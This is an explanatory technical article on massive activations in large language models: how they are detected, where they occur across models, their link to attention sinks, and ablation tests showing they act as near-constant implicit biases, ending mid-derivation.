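# Massive Activations on First and Delimiter Tokens in Large Language Models

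## What massive activations are and the parts of a transformer they involve

Massive activations are a handful of extremely large numbers that appear inside many large language models while they process text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues (2024) fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, and looked at the numbers in a middle layer. Each sentence produced about 40,000 numbers, with a median magnitude near 0.2. At most four were massive, and the largest was about 2,000, roughly 10,000 times the median.

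The positions of these four numbers hardly depend on what the sentence is about. LLaMA2-7B keeps 4,096 numbers for every piece of text it reads, and the massive ones appear only at indices 1415 and 2533, on the first piece and on the first period or newline. Their values also stay nearly the same from one sentence to the next, and setting them to zero stops the model from working. Explaining this behavior involves most of the parts of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

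### Tokens and the hidden state

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token in a table and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each position, it then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token's vector between layers is called its hidden state, or residual stream. Each coordinate of the hidden state is a channel, so channel 1415 is the same coordinate for every token. An activation is the value in one channel of one token's hidden state.

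Papers also use "hidden state" for the whole table of these vectors, with one row per token. The 40,000 activations above form a table with about ten rows and 4,096 columns, one for each channel. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) calls a token with massive activations a spike token and a channel in which they occur a spike channel.

A layer adds to the hidden state. It doesn't overwrite it:

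$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $F_\ell$ stands for everything that layer $\ell$ computes. In practice a layer consists of two blocks, an attention block and then a feed-forward block, and each adds its own output in turn. (LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers and therefore 64 blocks. Some papers count layers and others count blocks, so the feed-forward block of layer 2 is also block 4.) Applying the equation repeatedly gives

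$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} F_j(h_{j-1}),$$

which is the original token vector plus everything that any layer has written since. Nothing in this sum fades with depth. If an early layer writes 2,000 into a channel and the later layers write ordinary small values there, the channel stays near 2,000 until some layer writes about −2,000.

### RMSNorm

One might expect normalisation to prevent this, since transformers contain a lot of it. It doesn't, because of where it sits. In the "pre-norm" arrangement that most current models use, each block reads a rescaled copy of the hidden state, while the hidden state itself carries on at full size. LLaMA models rescale with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for the older LayerNorm:

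$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \frac{h_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}$$

The number of channels is $d$, and $g_i$ is a learned gain for channel $i$. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the vector's mean first. Multiplying the vector by a positive constant multiplies its RMS by the same constant, so the output doesn't change. A block therefore has access to the proportions between channels but not to their overall size.

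A made-up example shows how RMS normalization affects a spike token. If a token has 4,096 channels, all of magnitude 0.2, its RMS is 0.2 and, ignoring the gains, every channel comes out with magnitude 1. If one channel is changed to 2,000, the RMS rises to about 31. That channel then comes out at about 64 and each of the others at about 0.006, so the next block receives almost nothing from the other channels.

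### Attention

The attention block is the only place where information moves between tokens. It multiplies each token's normalised vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) combines them in a formula to which language models add one term, the causal mask $M$:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

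For a given token, the block takes the dot product of its query with every token's key, which gives one score per token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. The mask adds zero to the scores of the token itself and of earlier tokens, and $-\infty$ to the scores of later ones, so that no prediction can draw on text that comes after it. The softmax then turns the scores $x_1, \dots, x_N$ into weights:

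$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_j}}$$

The output for the token is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_i p_i v_i$. A block runs many such computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and a final matrix merges the heads' outputs.

Because of the mask, the first token can attend only to itself, though every later token can attend to it. Its attention weight on itself is therefore always exactly 1, and its hidden state at any depth depends only on which token it is. The softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a head cannot give zero weight to everything, even when no earlier token is useful.

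An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and attribute it to the requirement that attention weights sum to one. Surplus weight must go somewhere, they argue, and training most easily puts it on the initial tokens because nearly all later tokens can attend to them.

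### The feed-forward block

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. The version in LLaMA and most of its successors has a gate:

$$F_{\mathrm{ffn}}(\tilde h) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\tilde h) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\tilde h)\right)$$

The matrices $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ each expand the normalised vector $\tilde h$, usually to three or four times as many channels. The block passes the $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ output through SiLU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. It then multiplies the two expanded vectors entry by entry ($\odot$), and $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ brings the result back to $d$ channels.

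The gated feed-forward block multiplies two factors computed from the same input, so where the gate is open, the output can grow with the square of how well the input matches certain rows of the matrices. RMSNorm has already fixed the input's overall size, so a very large output must come from the input's direction together with large weights. GPT-2 also has massive activations, but its older feed-forward block has no gate, so they don't require one.

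### Perplexity and the bias term

Most of the experiments change something inside a model and then measure how much worse its predictions get. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) measured a perplexity of 5.47 for the unmodified LLaMA2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between five or six equally likely tokens. A model that guessed uniformly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000.

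A linear layer of a neural network computes $y = Wx + b$. The matrix $W$ makes the output depend on the input $x$, while the bias term $b$ is a learned vector that the layer adds whatever $x$ is. The main claim of Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) is that massive activations behave like $b$. They are constants that the model needs, but the architecture has no dedicated parameters for them, so the model stores them in the hidden states of a few tokens. This is why they are called "implicit bias terms".

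The LLaMA architecture, as Shangwen Sun et al. (2026) describe it, has no bias term $b$ in its attention or feed-forward matrices. GPT-2 has one in all of them, yet both develop massive activations. So if the activations make up for something missing, it isn't simply the $b$ of a linear layer.

### Earlier sightings

Researchers observed parts of this phenomenon well before anyone connected them. The first observations came in 2019, when Clark and colleagues, and separately Kovaleva and colleagues, found that attention in BERT, an early Google language model, tends to concentrate on the special token that separates one passage from the next.

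The large values came to light through a different problem. Researchers often compare two hidden states by their cosine similarity, which is a sum with one term per channel:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split that sum into its terms for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which have 768 channels each. In the later layers, between one and five channels, called "rogue dimensions", dominated the sum. In the most extreme case, a single channel in one layer of XLNet supplied over 99% of the average similarity between randomly chosen tokens. Activations in such channels reach 3,000 in GPT-2's penultimate layer.

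Rogue dimensions differ somewhat from spike channels because they can be large at nearly every token, whereas massive activations are confined to a few. XLNet's worst channel, for example, averaged 180 over all tokens in the final layer. But Timkey and van Schijndel also plotted which tokens drove the extreme values, and found that the rogue dimensions in all four models were especially sensitive to the first position, to the "." token, or to both. From layer 2 to layer 11 of GPT-2, any two tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. In hindsight, these findings cover most of the phenomenon, in which a few channels take extreme values at the first token and the period, and the vector barely changes from one text to another.

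Timkey and van Schijndel could not find a purpose for the rogue dimensions. When they zeroed them in the final layer, the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed. By contrast, *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a research note from the AI safety company Conjecture, reports that zeroing the outlier channels of GPT-2 small has a large effect on the loss, though it leaves the mechanism open. These results may well be compatible. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a channel through the learned parameters of LayerNorm, so its large value still counted in the denominator that rescales all the other channels. They also did this at the end of the network, where little computation remained to be disrupted.

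Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) and Zhao and colleagues (2023) identified a few outlier weights in the normalisation layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, respectively, whose removal ruins the model. The one in LLaMA2-13B is at channel 2100, which Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) later identified as one of that model's two spike channels. In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner reported that the norm (length) of the first token's hidden-state vector in GPT-2 grows much faster through the layers than that of other tokens.

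Xiao and colleagues noticed the importance of the first tokens while trying to let chatbots run indefinitely without storing the keys and values of the whole conversation. The obvious method is to keep only the most recent ones, but LLaMA2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a 65,000-token book when it stored only the latest 1,024 tokens. Storing the book's first four tokens plus the latest 1,020 reduced the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning mattered little. The attention scores on the first tokens are so high that they make up much of the softmax denominator, and removing them shifts all the other attention weights far from their usual range in training.

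Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) connected the two lines of work. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of the second layer, and from the third layer on, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. The attention maps of Xiao and colleagues show the change at the same depth in this model, with local patterns in the first two layers and heavy attention to the first token in the rest. Sun et al. named massive activations, gave them a working definition, found them in a range of models, and argued that their function is to supply attention with a constant.

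Shangwen Sun et al. (2026) dispute that last step. They argue that massive activations and attention sinks occur together largely because of where current transformers place normalisation, and that one can suppress either without making the model worse.

Overlap in layers and tokens is not enough to settle the matter. How does one find massive activations in a new model? Are they constant and necessary in models other than the two LLaMA2 models that provided the first evidence? Which weights produce them, and why on the first token and the period? How do they affect attention, and when in training do they form? If a model can work without them, what has to change in its design? What should people do about them in models that already have them?

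## Detecting massive activations in a model

To find massive activations, Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) used a procedure that needs only the model's weights and some ordinary text:

1. Take about 100 long sequences. They used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each from RedPajama, an open collection of training text.
2. Run the model on each sequence and read the hidden state after every layer, not the values inside the attention or feed-forward block.
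3. For each layer, take the absolute value of every activation, list the largest few, and compute the median over all tokens and channels.
4. Count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.
5. Note the layer, channel and token of each one.

Step 3 uses absolute values because massive activations can be negative, as both are in LLaMA2-13B. It lists values by rank because percentiles are too coarse. For one 4,096-token sequence, a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B contains 16.8 million activations, and at most four of them are massive, so even the top 0.001% would consist almost entirely of ordinary values.

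A short sentence is often enough for a first look, and several papers plot their results for "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." But a short sentence may lack some of the tokens where massive activations appear. LLaMA2-7B, for example, has four massive activations when the text contains a period or a newline but only two when it contains neither.

### Applying the threshold

The next table gives the magnitudes that Mingjie Sun et al. report for one hidden state in each of three models. The last column gives the cutoff calculated from the median. Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B has eight feed-forward networks ("experts") in each layer and uses two for each token.

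| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th | 100th | Top 1% | Median | 1,000 × median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477.3 | 156.9 | 45.7 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 200 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 47.1 | 43.5 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 400 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,014.5 | 467.8 | 302.8 | 182.8 | 90.8 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 300 |

In LLaMA2-7B, the fourth-largest activation is about 2,400 times the median and meets both conditions. The fifth is above 100 but only about 785 times the median, so it fails, and the model has four massive activations. LLaMA2-13B has two, and its third-largest value, 51, falls far short of both conditions. In Mixtral, the fifth-largest value narrowly passes at 1,009 times the median, and the tenth fails at 609 times.

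These counts are a little soft at the edge. The medians in the table have only one decimal place, and a true median of 0.34 in Mixtral would put its fifth value at about 890 times the median. Mingjie Sun et al. call their definition "loose but broad", and they accept values "around" 1,000 times the median. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, made it a strict test of whether a model has any massive activations at all:

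$$\max(|h|) > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad \max(|h|) \ge 1000 \cdot \mathrm{median}(|h|)$$

Here $h$ is the whole hidden state, with one row per token. In all three models above, the second condition is the stricter one. The fixed value of 100 only matters in models whose median is below 0.1, because otherwise a thousand times the median is at least 100.

### Small models, and measures without a cutoff

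The threshold comes from models with billions of parameters, and smaller models can show the same pattern without meeting it. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) trained three models with 51, 203 and 380 million parameters. In one layer of the smallest, the leading channel grew to about 400 times the median, which stands out clearly but is still below the threshold.

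They therefore drop the cutoff. They find the token with the largest activations, take its hidden-state vector $x$ after each layer, and compute the max-to-median ratio:

$$r = \frac{\max_c |x_c|}{\mathrm{median}_c |x_c|}$$

The massive activation is then the largest channel of that token in the layer where $r$ is highest. The median here is over the channels of a single token, whereas the threshold of Mingjie Sun et al. uses the median over all tokens, so the 400 and the 1,000 are only roughly comparable.

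A more serious weakness is that this method can't come up empty. Every vector has a largest channel, whether or not it is much larger than the next one. To deal with this, McClendon and colleagues also report what they call isolation. Sort the token's channels by magnitude, $m_1 \ge m_2 \ge \dots$, and find the largest drop between neighbors:

$$\text{isolation} = \max_k \frac{m_k}{m_{k+1}}$$

A value near 1 means that the magnitudes fall off smoothly, and the "massive" channel is simply the largest. A large value means that a small group is much larger than the rest. Pythia-410m is an open model with public checkpoints from throughout training, and its value rose from near 1 at the start to about 17 by the end. The value stayed low in the three small models, but they also trained on much less text than Pythia did, so it's unclear whether size or training time explains the difference.

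One can apply the same idea roughly to the table above, although the table pools all tokens. Among the five largest values, the biggest drop in LLaMA2-13B is a factor of 15, after the second value, and in LLaMA2-7B it is a factor of 3, after the fourth. Both cutoffs agree with the threshold. In Mixtral the biggest drop is a factor of 5, after the second value, but the threshold admits all five. The count therefore depends partly on the definition for Mixtral, but hardly at all for LLaMA2-13B.

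Both the threshold and the max-to-median ratio depend on the median, which can itself change. Owen and colleagues trained several versions of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In the unmodified version, the largest activation was 1,416 and the median was 0.8, a ratio of 1,770. In a version with rescaled weights, the largest activation fell to 235, but the median also fell, to 0.2, so the ratio was about 1,175 and the model still counted as having massive activations.

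Another version, with an extra key and value in each attention head, had a largest activation of 1,512 and a median of 3.1. The ratio is only 488, which fails the strict test, but Owen and colleagues list this version as one where the massive activations remained. That seems sensible, since the largest value had not shrunk. A paper's claim to have removed massive activations is therefore hard to judge unless the paper reports the maximum and the median separately.

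### Which layers

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear after layer 2, stay at nearly the same value until layer 30, and shrink in the last two layers. Mingjie Sun et al. examined 25 language models and found that in most of them, massive activations similarly appear in the early layers, stay nearly constant through the middle layers, and shrink near the end. The top three activations also keep the same tokens and channels across the middle layers, so any middle layer of such a model can be used to find the spike channels and spike tokens.

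A massive activation often appears abruptly, growing from an ordinary value to a massive one in a single layer. It appears after layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and after layer 2 in Mistral-7B. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) locates this jump at layer 2 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 4 of 80 in Llama-3-70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B. The largest of these three models has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, but in all three the jump occurs in the first 5 or 6% of the layers.

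The plateau follows from the way layers add to the hidden state. The exceptions are more informative:

- In Phi-2 and the OPT models, the large values build up gradually over many layers.
- In Falcon-2-11B, they rise in several separate steps.
- In Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma-3 models from Google, they keep growing through much of the network. Owen and colleagues suspect the extra normalisation in these models, which rescale the output of each block as well as its input.
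- In Gemma-7B, the largest activation jumps at the last layer, where most models show a fall.

### Which channels

Each model has only a few spike channels, and they are the same for every input. They are 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral-8x7B. McClendon and colleagues likewise found that the top three channels of their 51-million-parameter model did not change across ten unrelated passages.

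The channel numbers are specific to a training run, not to the architecture. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random training seed have no overlap in their three largest channels, which are 357, 130 and 966 in the default version; 110, 345 and 27 in another; and 424, 584 and 216 in a third.

Fine-tuning leaves massive activations in the same channels. The chat versions of the LLaMA2 models have them in nearly the same places, with nearly the same values, as the base models. One can therefore reuse a model's channel numbers for any model fine-tuned from it, but a model trained from scratch needs a new search.

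The channel numbers may indicate how models are related. Mistral-7B and Mixtral both have a spike channel at 2070, which Mingjie Sun et al. take as a sign that Mistral AI built Mixtral from Mistral-7B. If all channels were equally likely to become spike channels, the chance that a given spike channel in Mistral-7B would also be one of Mixtral's two would be about 1 in 2,000.

### Which tokens

The spike tokens vary more between models. Mingjie Sun et al. sort the models they studied into three classes, based on runs without a BOS token:

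| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token, and the first period or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, delimiters (including commas), and some words such as "and", "from" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

The words in the last class are mostly conjunctions and prepositions, which carry little meaning of their own, but the class also includes some numerals. In LLaMA2-70B, "2" can be a spike token in a date or a year but isn't one everywhere. In sequences of 4,096 tokens, Mixtral's spike tokens lie mostly near the beginning, so not every "and" or comma has massive activations.

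Two models of the same family and generation can fall into different classes, as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B do. Fine-tuning can also slightly change which tokens spike. In Mixtral, the newline stopped being a spike token after instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to act as an assistant.

Massive activations don't always occur on tokens with little meaning. Owen and colleagues found them in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B on ordinary content words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". Nothing obvious distinguishes these words from their neighbors.

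### With or without a BOS token

Many models are designed to receive a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. Mingjie Sun et al. left it out by default and checked three models with it. Owen and colleagues object that most models are not trained or meant to run without the token, and they tested every model both ways. The token makes little difference in some models, but in others it determines whether massive activations appear at all.

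Oh and colleagues ran the clearest test of this. They took one short text and placed the BOS token at the start, in the middle or at the end of it:

| Model | No BOS token | BOS token first | BOS token after the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | First token and first period | BOS token and first period | No massive activation on the BOS token |
| LLaMA2-13B, Phi-3 | First token | BOS token | No massive activation on the BOS token |
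| Llama-3-8B | First token | BOS token | BOS token also has them |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B | First period | BOS token | First period and BOS token |
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | None | BOS token | BOS token has them |

In LLaMA2 and Phi-3, massive activations appear at the first position, regardless of which token is there. In the small Gemma-2 models they appear on the BOS token at any position, and in Llama-3-8B they appear in both cases. In Mistral-7B, their location depends on the BOS token. Without one, they appear on the first period. With one at the start, they appear on the BOS token and not on the period. If the BOS token comes after the period, they appear on both. This is consistent with a model that needs one such token and uses the first suitable one, since the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the period.

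Putting a BOS token in first position was the only setting in which every model tested had massive activations. Oh and colleagues use this setting for all their further work, and it is a good choice for comparing several models.

The two papers disagree about the first token in Mistral-7B. Mingjie Sun et al. list it among the model's spike tokens, but Oh and colleagues found no massive activation there without a BOS token. Both used the original version of the model, and Oh and colleagues used Mingjie Sun et al.'s code. The results may differ because of the first word in the text. A first token's hidden state depends only on which token it is, so a result for a text that begins with "Summer" may not hold for texts that begin differently. Neither paper systematically tests different first words.

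For the Gemma models, the perplexity measurements of Owen and colleagues suggest how to read a negative result. Without a BOS token, they found no massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B. But these models hardly work without it:

| Model | Perplexity on WikiText with BOS token | Without |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 5.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 122.60 |
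| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 311,000,000 |

Removing the BOS token from a Gemma model thus eliminates its massive activations but also breaks the model. The missing massive activations may not be the cause of the breakdown, since the model has also lost an input that was present throughout training. Gemma-3 models still have massive activations without a BOS token, although much smaller ones. Their perplexity also rises less, from 9.79 to 11.67 in the one-billion-parameter version.

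OLMo-2-7B, an open model released in late 2024, is a better example of a model without massive activations. Owen and colleagues found none in it, with or without a BOS token, and its perplexity on WikiText is about 5.7 either way. Massive activations are therefore common but not universal among working language models. The earlier OLMo-7B does have them, so something that changed between the two generations must account for the difference.

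### Massive activations are not outlier features

Research on compressing language models had already described large values under another name. Dettmers and colleagues (2022), who wanted to run models with 8-bit numbers, identified what they called outlier features. By their definition, as Mingjie Sun et al. restate it, a channel is an outlier feature if its activations exceed 6.0 in magnitude

- in more than 25% of the layers,
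- at more than 6% of the tokens, and
- on more than 90 out of 100 sequences.

An outlier feature is an entire channel that is fairly large at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single number. In LLaMA2-7B, the outlier feature threshold of 6 is 30 times the median magnitude, while a massive activation has to reach about 1,000 times the median.

Mingjie Sun et al. applied both definitions to the same models. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them was a spike channel. An outlier feature must be above 6 at 6% or more of tokens, which is about 246 tokens in a sequence of 4,096, while LLaMA2-7B has massive activations on only two. A spike channel would therefore qualify only if it were also above 6 at a couple of hundred other tokens. The spike channels did not meet this condition, and their values outside the spike tokens are unremarkable.

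The separation depends on long sequences. In a ten-token sentence, the first token is 10% of the tokens, so a spike channel would pass the 6% condition even if it were large only on that token.

A model can have both massive activations and outlier features. Without a BOS token, Gemma-2-27B has noticeably large values in the same channels at every token and no single token stands out, which is the pattern of an outlier feature. When the input starts with a BOS token, that token's values are more than ten times those of the other tokens.

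The distinction matters because a method that works for one kind of channel may not work for the other. A single scaling factor per channel suits a channel whose values are large at every token. In a spike channel, the same factor would have to cover a value of 2,000 at one token and values near 0.2 at thousands of others.

### Hybrid models with linear attention

All the models so far use full attention in every layer, at a cost that grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a table $S_t$ of fixed size, which it updates at each token $t$:

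$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t S_t W_O$$

Here $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's query, key and value (as row vectors), $F_t$ controls how much of the old table is kept, and $W_O$ is the output matrix. The table has limited capacity, and such models are worse at recalling details from far back. Several recent model families, including Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H, therefore interleave many layers of this or a similar kind, which need less compute, with a few layers of full attention.

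In models that combine linear and full attention, massive activations often do not stay large across a long run of layers. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied 24-layer models with five kinds of linear attention and different shares of full attention. The large values peak in the layer just before each full-attention layer and drop again after it. Checking only one middle layer could therefore miss them.

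The token with the largest activation also changes more often from layer to layer than in an ordinary transformer. If one simply lists the largest values at each layer, one may be following several different tokens without noticing. Su and colleagues first choose the token that receives the most attention and then follow only that one:

$$t^\star = \arg\max_{1 \le t < T} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|\,H\,(T-t)} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{I}} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{q=t+1}^{T} A^{(\ell,h)}_{q,t}$$

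$A^{(\ell,h)}_{q,t}$ is the attention weight from token $q$ to token $t$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The sum runs over all full-attention layers $\mathcal{I}$, all $H$ heads and all later tokens. Dividing by $T-t$, the number of later tokens, keeps early tokens from scoring higher simply because more tokens can attend to them. The method selects the token with the highest score, using attention alone, so it doesn't assume that the token has massive activations. It then records the largest magnitude across all channels of that token's hidden state at each layer.

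With one full-attention layer in every twelve, the chosen token peaked immediately before full attention in at least 99.4% of cases, for all five kinds of linear attention and two model sizes. Picking a layer at random would give 9.1%, but this comparison somewhat overstates the result, because tokens that attract little attention also peaked there in 41 to 94% of cases. The height of the peak separates the two kinds of token better. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with Gated DeltaNet, the kind of linear attention that Qwen3.5 uses, the chosen token's peak was about 8 times its highest value in the preceding linear-attention layers, compared with about 1.2 times for tokens that attract little attention.

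Activations drop less between peaks when more of the layers use full attention. Su and colleagues measured how much of the peak height remains in the linear layers between two peaks. For the same Gated DeltaNet model, the figure was 18% with one full-attention layer in twelve, 27% with one in six, and 78% with one in three. An ordinary transformer, which uses full attention in every layer, has a plateau instead of separate peaks.

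These comparisons cover finished models, in which the effects of depth and layer type could be hard to separate. Su and colleagues therefore also trained models with 340 million parameters and a single full-attention layer, placed early, in the middle or late, and the peak moved with that layer. In one larger model, they tracked a single channel and found that layer 11 wrote the large value, then layer 12 attended heavily to that token and cancelled most of the value. An ordinary transformer goes through the same stages, but nearly all of its layers lie between the writing and the cancelling.

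The pattern recurs in 12 public models from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. Peak heights vary considerably between these models and do not rise steadily with size, but peak positions are consistently tied to the full-attention layers. In a hybrid model, the layers to check are therefore those directly before full attention, and a peak's position is a more reliable sign than its height.

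## Testing whether the values are constant and needed

Massive activations appear in the same channels whatever the text is about, but a fixed location does not make a value constant, and a huge value could still be useless. Mingjie Sun et al. tested both points on LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, in four steps:

1. **Variation.** Run the model on 100 sequences and record the mean and standard deviation of the largest activations, along with those of a few ordinary ones.
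2. **Set to mean.** Run the model on test text up to the layer where massive activations first appear, which is layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model. Replace each massive activation with its mean and let the remaining layers run as usual.
3. **Set to zero.** Do the same, but replace each massive activation with zero.
4. **Control.** Set equally many activations to zero, this time choosing ones whose average magnitude is close to the median.

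Steps 2 to 4 change the hidden state only once, but later layers are unlikely to restore a deleted value. Shangwen Sun et al. found that in ordinary runs, the amounts the middle blocks add to the spike channels are typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the massive activations.

### How much the values vary

| Activation | LLaMA2-7B, mean ± SD | SD relative to mean | LLaMA2-13B, mean ± SD | SD relative to mean |
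|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | 5.5% | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 | 1.1% |
| Second largest | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | 5.5% | −787.8 ± 8.0 | 1.0% |
| At the top 1% | −0.14 ± 0.6 | about 430% | 0.9 ± 0.7 | about 80% |
| At the top 10% | 0.0 ± 0.5 | undefined | −0.3 ± 0.8 | about 270% |
| At the median | 0.2 ± 0.3 | about 150% | −0.3 ± 0.6 | about 200% |

Each of the last three rows follows a single position that Mingjie Sun et al. chose in the hidden state for its average magnitude. The massive activations vary by 1 to 6% of their mean, while the ordinary activations vary by roughly as much as their mean or more.

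This comparison somewhat overstates how constant the massive activations are. Ordinary activations have means near zero, so almost any variation is large in proportion. In absolute terms, the largest activation in the 7B model varies far more, with a standard deviation of 141 compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for ordinary activations. Variation that large could in principle carry a good deal of information about the text, so a small relative spread doesn't show that the variation has no effect on later layers.

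The two massive activations in each model have almost the same relative spread, 5.5% for both in one model and 1.1% and 1.0% in the other. One would expect this if they rise and fall together, and Shangwen Sun et al. find that spike channels do keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. RMSNorm removes any factor the channels share, so most of the variation probably never reaches the next block.

Mingjie Sun et al. left out the BOS token, which makes this a better test. If every text began with the same BOS token, the causal mask would make all activations at that position, massive or not, identical in every run, and setting them to their mean would change nothing. Without it, the texts begin with different tokens, and in LLaMA2-13B, where only the first token has massive activations, all of the 1% variation comes from this difference.

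A hundred sequences can include at most a hundred different first tokens, so Shangwen Sun et al. placed each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary in first position and checked whether massive activations appeared. Of these, 31,887 became spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B and 31,889 in LLaMA2-13B. The exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text.

### Overwriting the values

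Mingjie Sun et al. computed the means on RedPajama and then measured perplexity on three other collections: WikiText, C4 (web pages) and PG-19 (old books). They also tested the models on five question sets zero-shot, meaning without worked examples. The sets cover yes/no reading questions, physical common sense, ambiguous pronouns, and school science at two levels of difficulty.

| Model | Intervention | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Mean zero-shot accuracy |
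|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |

Setting the values to their mean has almost no effect. Perplexity rises by at most 0.02, and accuracy falls by at most 0.02 percentage points. The means computed on RedPajama also work for three other collections of text.

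Setting the massive activations to zero reduces both models' average accuracy on the five question sets to slightly below chance. Random guessing would score about 40%, because three of the sets offer two answers per question and the other two usually offer four. In LLaMA2-13B, the intervention changes only two of the roughly 21 million activations in the hidden state of a 4,096-token text.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a computer reports it as infinite when that loss is too large to exponentiate, or when the model gives a correct token a probability that rounds to zero. Owen and colleagues repeated the zero test on LLaMA2-7B with a BOS token and measured a perplexity of 8,977 on WikiText, which is finite but still means the model is ruined. The difference between the 7B model's infinite perplexity and the 13B model's 5,729 therefore doesn't show that the 7B model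 depends more on its massive activations.

The control caused no drop in performance, so zeroing a few arbitrary activations isn't enough to cause the damage. But the control is weak because zeroing a median-sized activation changes it by about 0.2, while zeroing the largest activation in the 7B model changes it by about 2,500. The control therefore cannot separate the importance of these particular activations from the effect of such a large change.

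The mean test partly fills this gap. In the 7B model, it typically shifts the largest activation by roughly its standard deviation of 141, about 700 times the median magnitude, without harming performance. A large absolute change is therefore not harmful in itself, at least when the new value stays close to the usual one.

### From the results to "bias term"

A bias term is the same for every input, and the output depends on it. To see which result supports which half of this description, one can split a massive activation on input $x$ into its mean and its deviation from the mean:

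$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

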